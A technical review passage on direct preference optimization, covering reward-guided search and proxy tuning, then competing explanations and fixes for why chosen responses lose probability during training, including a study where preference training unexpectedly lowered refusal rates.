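Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to overestimation. The highest of n noisy scores tends to be too high, by roughly σ√(2 log n) when the noise has standard deviation σ, so a larger pool makes a wrong step more likely to outscore the right one. They also cite a 2025 finding by Luo and colleagues that the Q-functions implicit in fine-tuned models overestimate value and degrade beam search.

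Overestimation alone cannot explain why accuracy would fall below that of a single sample. The overestimation theory assumes that errors are equally large for right and wrong steps, so the top-scoring candidate is still more likely to be right than one picked at random, however many candidates there are. Search would do harm only if wrong steps tended to score higher than right ones, as they might if fluent but empty steps have the lowest perplexity. That is closer to the degeneration found in ordinary language models than to random noise in a learned reward.

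### Searching on the log ratio

One can search for reward itself by scoring prefixes with their total log ratio, which leaves out the reference term. For a finished response, this score is the total reward minus V*(s₀), so an exact search would return the response with the highest reward. A greedy search can still miss that response because the log ratio of an unfinished response depends on a soft value. In the two-token example, it would wrongly start with A.

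Without the reference term, nothing discourages text that the reference policy would almost never write, and the log ratio is least reliable for such text. As another way to keep candidates plausible, Rafailov and colleagues point to V-STaR, in which one model writes several solutions and a DPO-trained model ranks them. They suggest that using a separate model to propose candidates helps prevent the search from exploiting errors in the reward.

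Zhou and colleagues' weak-to-strong search applies this idea to unfinished text. A large, frozen model samples several short continuations of each beam. The search totals the log ratios from a pair of small models, one before and one after DPO, and keeps the continuations with the highest totals. With a pair of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models as guides, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the DPO-trained guide scored only 13.2% alone. With a pair of Tulu models, whose tuned member scored 9.5%, the large model's win rate was 39.1%.

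These experiments also offer some evidence that the log ratio of an unfinished response works as a value. The researchers compared their method with a baseline that samples the same number of complete responses and picks the one with the highest log ratio, without scoring unfinished text. This baseline raised the 70B model to 36.6% with the Zephyr pair and 36.0% with the Tulu pair. Their method, which discards weak prefixes during generation, did better in all ten combinations of a large model and a guide, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

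Berdoz and colleagues use a single DPO-trained model and its reference model. At each step, their method considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the DPO model and picks the one with the highest log ratio. On OLMo 2, an open model family, a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred the method's outputs to greedy decoding from the DPO model in 71.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. In a human study of a smaller model, people preferred the method to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time, but this is weaker support because the study collected only 502 judgments across all its comparisons.

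When they replaced this greedy choice with a beam search over log ratios, scores on the Skywork dataset fell rapidly as they added beams, even with a stricter filter that admitted only tokens with at least 70% of the top token's probability. Ordinary beam search had little effect on the same dataset. Adding beams to the log-ratio search helped only after they stopped applying the log ratio at positions where the next token was highly predictable. The drop in scores supports the view that DPO's implicit reward is easy to over-optimize, but it doesn't establish that over-optimization caused the long summaries in the 2024 experiment.

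### Proxy tuning

Log ratios can also change the probabilities from which a program samples, without any search. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) takes the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and its untuned version and adds it to the logits of a large untuned model. The next-token probabilities become

π(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) × [π_tuned(a|s)/π_untuned(a|s)]^λ,

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment and is 1 for a simple sum of logits. If the small model is optimal for some reward, the ratio in brackets is exp(A*(s,a)/β), so the small pair does the job of a trained critic. (Rafailov and colleagues set the exponent to β, which should leave exp(A*). They print exp(βA*), which is correct only when β = 1.)

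The result isn't exactly the policy that tuning the large model would produce. The small model's soft advantage depends on how the small model would continue the response, and the large model may continue it better. For example, a first step that leads to a difficult proof could be a poor choice for the small model but a good one for the large model.

Proxy tuning still works well in practice. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) extends it to byte-level predictions, so the models no longer need to share a vocabulary, and finds that a proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently beats both the untuned large model and the small tuned one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, proxy tuning at its best setting was better than weak-to-strong search at making film reviews positive, where changing single words is often enough, but worse at summarization.

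## The prediction that chosen responses become less likely

In many DPO runs, both the chosen and the rejected responses become less likely, though one would expect the chosen ones to become more likely. The loss still falls because the rejected responses lose probability faster, so the gap between the log ratios grows. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

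Rafailov and colleagues argued that DPO should have this effect, and presented their argument as the first mathematical explanation of it.

### The average log ratio

The argument starts with a token's log ratio, averaged over tokens sampled from the reference policy:

Σ_a π_ref(a|s) β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The divergence has the two policies in the opposite order from the training penalty because the average is over samples from the reference policy, not the trained policy. The same identity holds for complete responses. At the start of training the policies are equal, so both sides are zero. Any change in the policy makes the divergence positive and the average log ratio negative.

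The identity applies to samples from the reference model, but the puzzle is about chosen responses. Rafailov and colleagues connect the two by noting that practitioners commonly fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses before DPO. If the fine-tuned reference has the same distribution as the chosen responses, the identity applies to them too, so they must become less likely on average.

They compared training with and without this fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, when training followed fine-tuning, the log ratios of chosen and rejected responses both fell, while the margin between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average log ratio showed little trend, and the log ratio of chosen responses stayed above zero. They also trained a policy for a robot bin-picking task with Contrastive Preference Learning, the regret-based method. The policy's log ratios fell with prior fine-tuning and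 rose without it.

### How much the identity explains

The identity is a form of Gibbs' inequality. Samples from a distribution have a higher average log-probability under that distribution than under any other. So a reference that perfectly matches the distribution of chosen responses already gives them the highest possible average, and any change to its distribution lowers that average. Training on reversed labels would lower it, and so would adding random noise to the network's weights. The result involves no rewards and no Bellman equation, so observing a fall in the average doesn't support the token-level derivation.

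The extension to chosen responses assumes that the reference matches them. In the two-token example, suppose both responses in each pair come from the uniform reference and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. At the optimum, the average log ratio is −0.329 over all responses, as the identity implies, but it is −0.690 over the rejected responses and +0.032 over the chosen ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) therefore overstates the argument when it summarizes it as showing that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely.

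When both responses come from the reference, the average log ratio of the chosen ones is half the average margin minus β KL(π_ref ‖ π). In the example, this is 0.361 − 0.329 = 0.032. This average can be positive or negative, depending on β. With the same rewards and labels but β = 0.1, it is −0.205.

If we instead fit the reference to the chosen responses, as the argument assumes, AA and AB each have a reference probability of 0.298, BA has 0.308 and BB has 0.096. (BB is sometimes the chosen response because labelers make mistakes and because some pairs contain it twice.) With β = 1, the log probability of chosen responses changes by an average of −0.134 at the optimum. But AA, AB and BA, which make up 90% of the chosen responses, all become more likely. The average falls only because BB drops to about a tenth of its reference probability. The identity therefore can't explain why most individual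 chosen responses would become less likely.

A real reference model also never matches its training data exactly. If a dataset has one chosen response per prompt, an exact match would give each of those responses a probability of 1. A fine-tuned model learns a broader distribution, so the argument applies at best to new responses of the same kind. Further training could still raise the probability of the responses in the dataset by memorizing them.

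Displacement can also occur without prior fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues found it in base models that had not been fine-tuned on chosen responses. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found it on Reddit summaries starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model. The curves with and without fine-tuning fit the argument, but they also have a simpler explanation. A model that has never been trained on human summaries starts by assigning them a low probability, which leaves more room for an increase.

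The DPO derivation gives a better reason to expect some chosen responses to become less likely. At the optimum, a response's total log ratio is its reward minus the prompt's soft value, V*(prompt), so a response should lose probability whenever its reward is below that value. A smaller β raises the soft value, so fewer responses exceed it. With β = 0.1 in the example, AA falls from 25% to 22% even though it beats BB in ten out of eleven comparisons, because BA is slightly better and gains probability at its expense. This kind of displacement is correct, and it follows from the 2023 derivation as easily as from the token-level one.

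### A loss that depends only on the margin

Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Training could move these to 0.6 and 0.05, or to 0.06 and 0.005. Both changes triple the ratio between the two probabilities, so the DPO loss is the same. In the second case, over 93% of the probability belongs to responses that nobody compared.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. Given any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by the same factor, distribute the remaining probability among the other responses in any way, and still minimize the loss. The two-token example had the same freedom when labelers never saw AB. A typical dataset has only two responses per prompt, so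 the loss constrains the policy even less.

Pipano and colleagues prove that an objective that favors displacement leads to the same DPO loss as the usual one. In this objective, the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so moving probability elsewhere incurs no penalty. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimal policy for this objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

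These results show that DPO permits displacement, but they don't explain why it happens. The loss would be just as low if both responses became more likely. If a policy stored a separate adjustable score for every response, one gradient step on a single pair would always raise the chosen response's probability. But real networks share parameters, so lowering the rejected response's probability also affects the chosen one's. The competing explanations differ mainly in how they describe this interference.

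### Similar text and similar hidden representations

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give a simple condition for the interference to win. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. To a first approximation, one small training step on the pair changes the chosen response's log-probability by a positive multiple of

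‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen response, and the second from lowering that of the rejected one. The chosen response becomes less likely if the two gradients overlap enough and the rejected response's gradient is longer. When Jian and colleagues tracked this expression in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it started positive and later turned negative, while the log-probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then fell. To counter this, they add a penalty whenever the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one.

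Arka Pal and colleagues (2024) had earlier attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes to the text turn one response into the other, as when two solutions to a sum differ in a single digit. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model.

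Razin and colleagues argue that the fall in the chosen response's probability depends on similarity inside the network. They reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers, then ran DPO ten times, each time on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during each run, averaged over the ten runs.

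| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

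Training a model with "No" as the chosen response and "Never" as the rejected one can make it output "Yes". The network first summarizes the prefix as a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Each token has its own output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden vector. DPO can have this effect because it moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's.

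Suppose the output vectors contain just one number, which measures how negative a word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so training makes the hidden vector less negative. A step of size 1 changes the logit of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. (Training also adjusts the output vectors, which this illustration leaves out.)

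For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden vectors at every position. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and H_l the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

Apart from its sign, the score has the same form as Jian and colleagues' condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely, and it sets certain coefficients to one because they are mostly positive in practice.

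They tested the score by ranking the pairs in two preference datasets and training on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, though it rose in groups with low scores. When they ranked pairs by edit distance instead, the likelihood of chosen responses rose in almost every group. This is strong evidence against edit distance as a general explanation, although it could still matter for special datasets, such as those with near-identical solutions to arithmetic problems.

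Nearly all the inner products between hidden vectors are positive, so CHES tends to be high when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one. Part of its success could therefore come from detecting length. Testing CHES on groups of pairs with matched lengths would have shown whether it does.

### Pushing down responses that are already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses to a "squeezing effect" that appears when DPO runs for too long on responses the model didn't generate itself.

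After two responses diverge, each continues from its own prefix, so at the rejected response's later positions, training lowers one token's probability without pushing a chosen token up. Suppose that at one such position the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, two others have 0.25 and 0.1, and the rejected token has 0.05. A gradient step that lowers the rejected token's log-probability also raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. After a step of size 1 on the logits, the four probabilities are about 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. The most likely token becomes more likely, while the other three become less likely, including the two that training did not target. If the network applies this change to similar positions in the chosen response, that response can become less likely too.

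*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the same theory, adds that squeezing gets stronger as the rejected response becomes less likely. DPO keeps making that response less likely, so squeezing gets stronger during training. This would explain why the probability of chosen responses often rises at first and falls later, as it did in Jian and colleagues' experiment.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the theory to models that process images as well as text. It attributes squeezing to easy negatives, which are rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient from the rejected response can remain large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* instead attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply,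 and proposes a method that steers training toward flatter regions.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the drop in the chosen response's probability to the rejected response, but gives a different reason. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π_θ(y_l|x), which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Reducing the rejected response's probability can thus drive the loss toward zero, whatever happens to the chosen response.

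The 1/π factor overstates the problem because networks adjust logits, not probabilities. The derivative of a single token's probability with respect to its own logit is π(1 − π), which cancels the 1/π and leaves 1 − π, so the result never exceeds 1. The push is still uneven, since it is nearly 1 for an unlikely rejected token and nearly 0 for a chosen token whose probability is already close to 1. This imbalance is much closer to the squeezing account than to an exploding gradient.

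Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Under DPO, chosen and rejected responses both fell, and so did the total probability of the two together. They then compared three modified losses:

- DPO-Positive raised the chosen responses and stayed close to the reference. In a separate toy problem, however, it barely raised some chosen responses and let uncompared ones gain.
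- Adding the usual fine-tuning loss on chosen responses pushed their probability toward 100%. At common settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the added loss), the extra term pulls the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and the model moved far from the reference.
- Their own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. Pushing the rejected response toward zero then gains little. With an equal mixture and a single pair, the chosen response can't fall below half its reference probability as long as the loss never rises.

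Bounded DPO scored 27.2 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and DPO scored 25.3. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they scored 74.3 and 72.7. Each result comes from one run on 541 prompts, so differences of this size could be noise.

Weakening the push against rejected responses may also hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this push from the push toward chosen responses, and suggests that the push against rejected responses may help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning to prompts unlike those in the training data.

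### Interference between prompts

Kim and colleagues focus on which responses the dataset contains. They prove that, without interference between responses, one gradient step makes a response more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model currently implies. The implied share is one half at the start of training, so a response that wins its only comparison should become more likely.

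They checked this with a single preference pair. After one training step, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while the likelihood of unrelated responses hardly changed. After one step on the whole dataset, however, many chosen responses became less likely. They conclude that updates for one prompt also affect the likelihood of related responses elsewhere in the data.

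This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' experiments, in which training on a single prompt was enough to make the chosen response much less likely. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues trained for only one step, whereas Razin and colleagues trained for longer and deliberately included tokens with similar meanings. In other experiments, the probability of chosen responses also rose before it fell. Spillover between prompts can still make displacement worse, and Razin and colleagues derive conditions under which additional pairs do so.

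Kim and colleagues recommend using better responses in the training data. They replaced the chosen responses with the best of several samples, as scored by a reward model, then repeated this with samples from the improved model. After two rounds, the resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 58.6% of comparisons. This supports the advice about data quality, but a win rate doesn't show whether the chosen responses stopped becoming less likely.

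### Falls that continue from one epoch to the next

Average curves can hide what happens to individual responses, so Pipano and colleagues tracked each chosen response separately. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in every later epoch.

Under a modified loss, SquaredPO, the figure was only 4.21%. SquaredPO divides each log ratio in the DPO loss by π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). A response at a quarter of its reference probability then has an implicit reward of −5.5β instead of −1.4β, so a much smaller fall in the rejected response's probability produces the same margin. Pipano and colleagues also interpret the division as a stronger penalty on any chosen response whose probability has fallen, which pulls that probability back toward its reference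 value.

The pattern was much weaker in a second setting. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, 35.57% of the responses that fell in the first epoch kept falling under DPO, compared with 1.64% under SquaredPO. So DPO doesn't always make nearly all of these responses keep falling. The results are consistent with a self-reinforcing effect, as squeezing should be, but a steady drift in one direction would produce the same pattern.

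The summaries also became worse as training continued. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary to the original model's.

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline in quality, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's. It may have prevented harm mainly by changing the model less. The probability of chosen responses still fell on average under SquaredPO, though it fell less.

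### Where the probability goes

The accounts overlap, and several mechanisms could operate in the same run. They do make some different predictions.

| Account | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Average-log-ratio identity | New samples from the reference become less likely on average after any change to the policy, even with random labels |
| Similar text | The fall is largest for pairs with the smallest edit distance |
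| Similar hidden vectors | The fall follows CHES, and words with the opposite meaning can gain |
| Squeezing | The fall grows as the rejected response becomes unlikely, and the model's likeliest output gains |
| Gradient of the rejected term | Limiting that term prevents the fall, however similar the responses are |
| Interference between prompts | A chosen response that rises when trained alone can fall when trained with related prompts |

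Jian and colleagues' arithmetic experiment supports the prediction about the most likely output. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model, then trained the model with DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones, excluding its most likely answer. The correct answers became more likely, but so did the excluded answer.

In the one-token experiments, squeezing should have raised the probabilities of the chosen tokens, because these were usually the model's most likely outputs already. Their average probabilities in the table were between 0.65 and 0.99 before they fell. The direction of the output vectors explains both this fall and the rise of "Yes". Squeezing seems more relevant to long training on longer responses, where the chosen response is rarely the most likely one.

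The success of Bounded DPO is less informative. It fits the account based on the rejected term, but any method that limits the push against rejected responses would also reduce squeezing and interference. To test the remaining accounts against one another, researchers would need pairs that differ in CHES but match in length and in the initial probability of the rejected response.

### When the fall does harm

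Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. So is a shift from a decent summary to a better one that labelers never saw, and the optimal policy would make that shift too. Because DPO has often improved general instruction following, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may usually be benign there.

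Refusals are different, because a model that becomes less likely to refuse a dangerous request may comply with it instead. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set and trained models to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Results on test prompts were similar. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

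Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have the highest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

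Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is drastic, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that similar pairs may still contain useful information about which response is better. Their method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each change raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It then combines the results into an update, without applying the DPO loss to those pairs. The update targets the chosen response's own probability as well as its margin over the rejected response. They report better benchmark results than existing methods on several model families, and changes in the probabilities of individual pairs consistent with less displacement.
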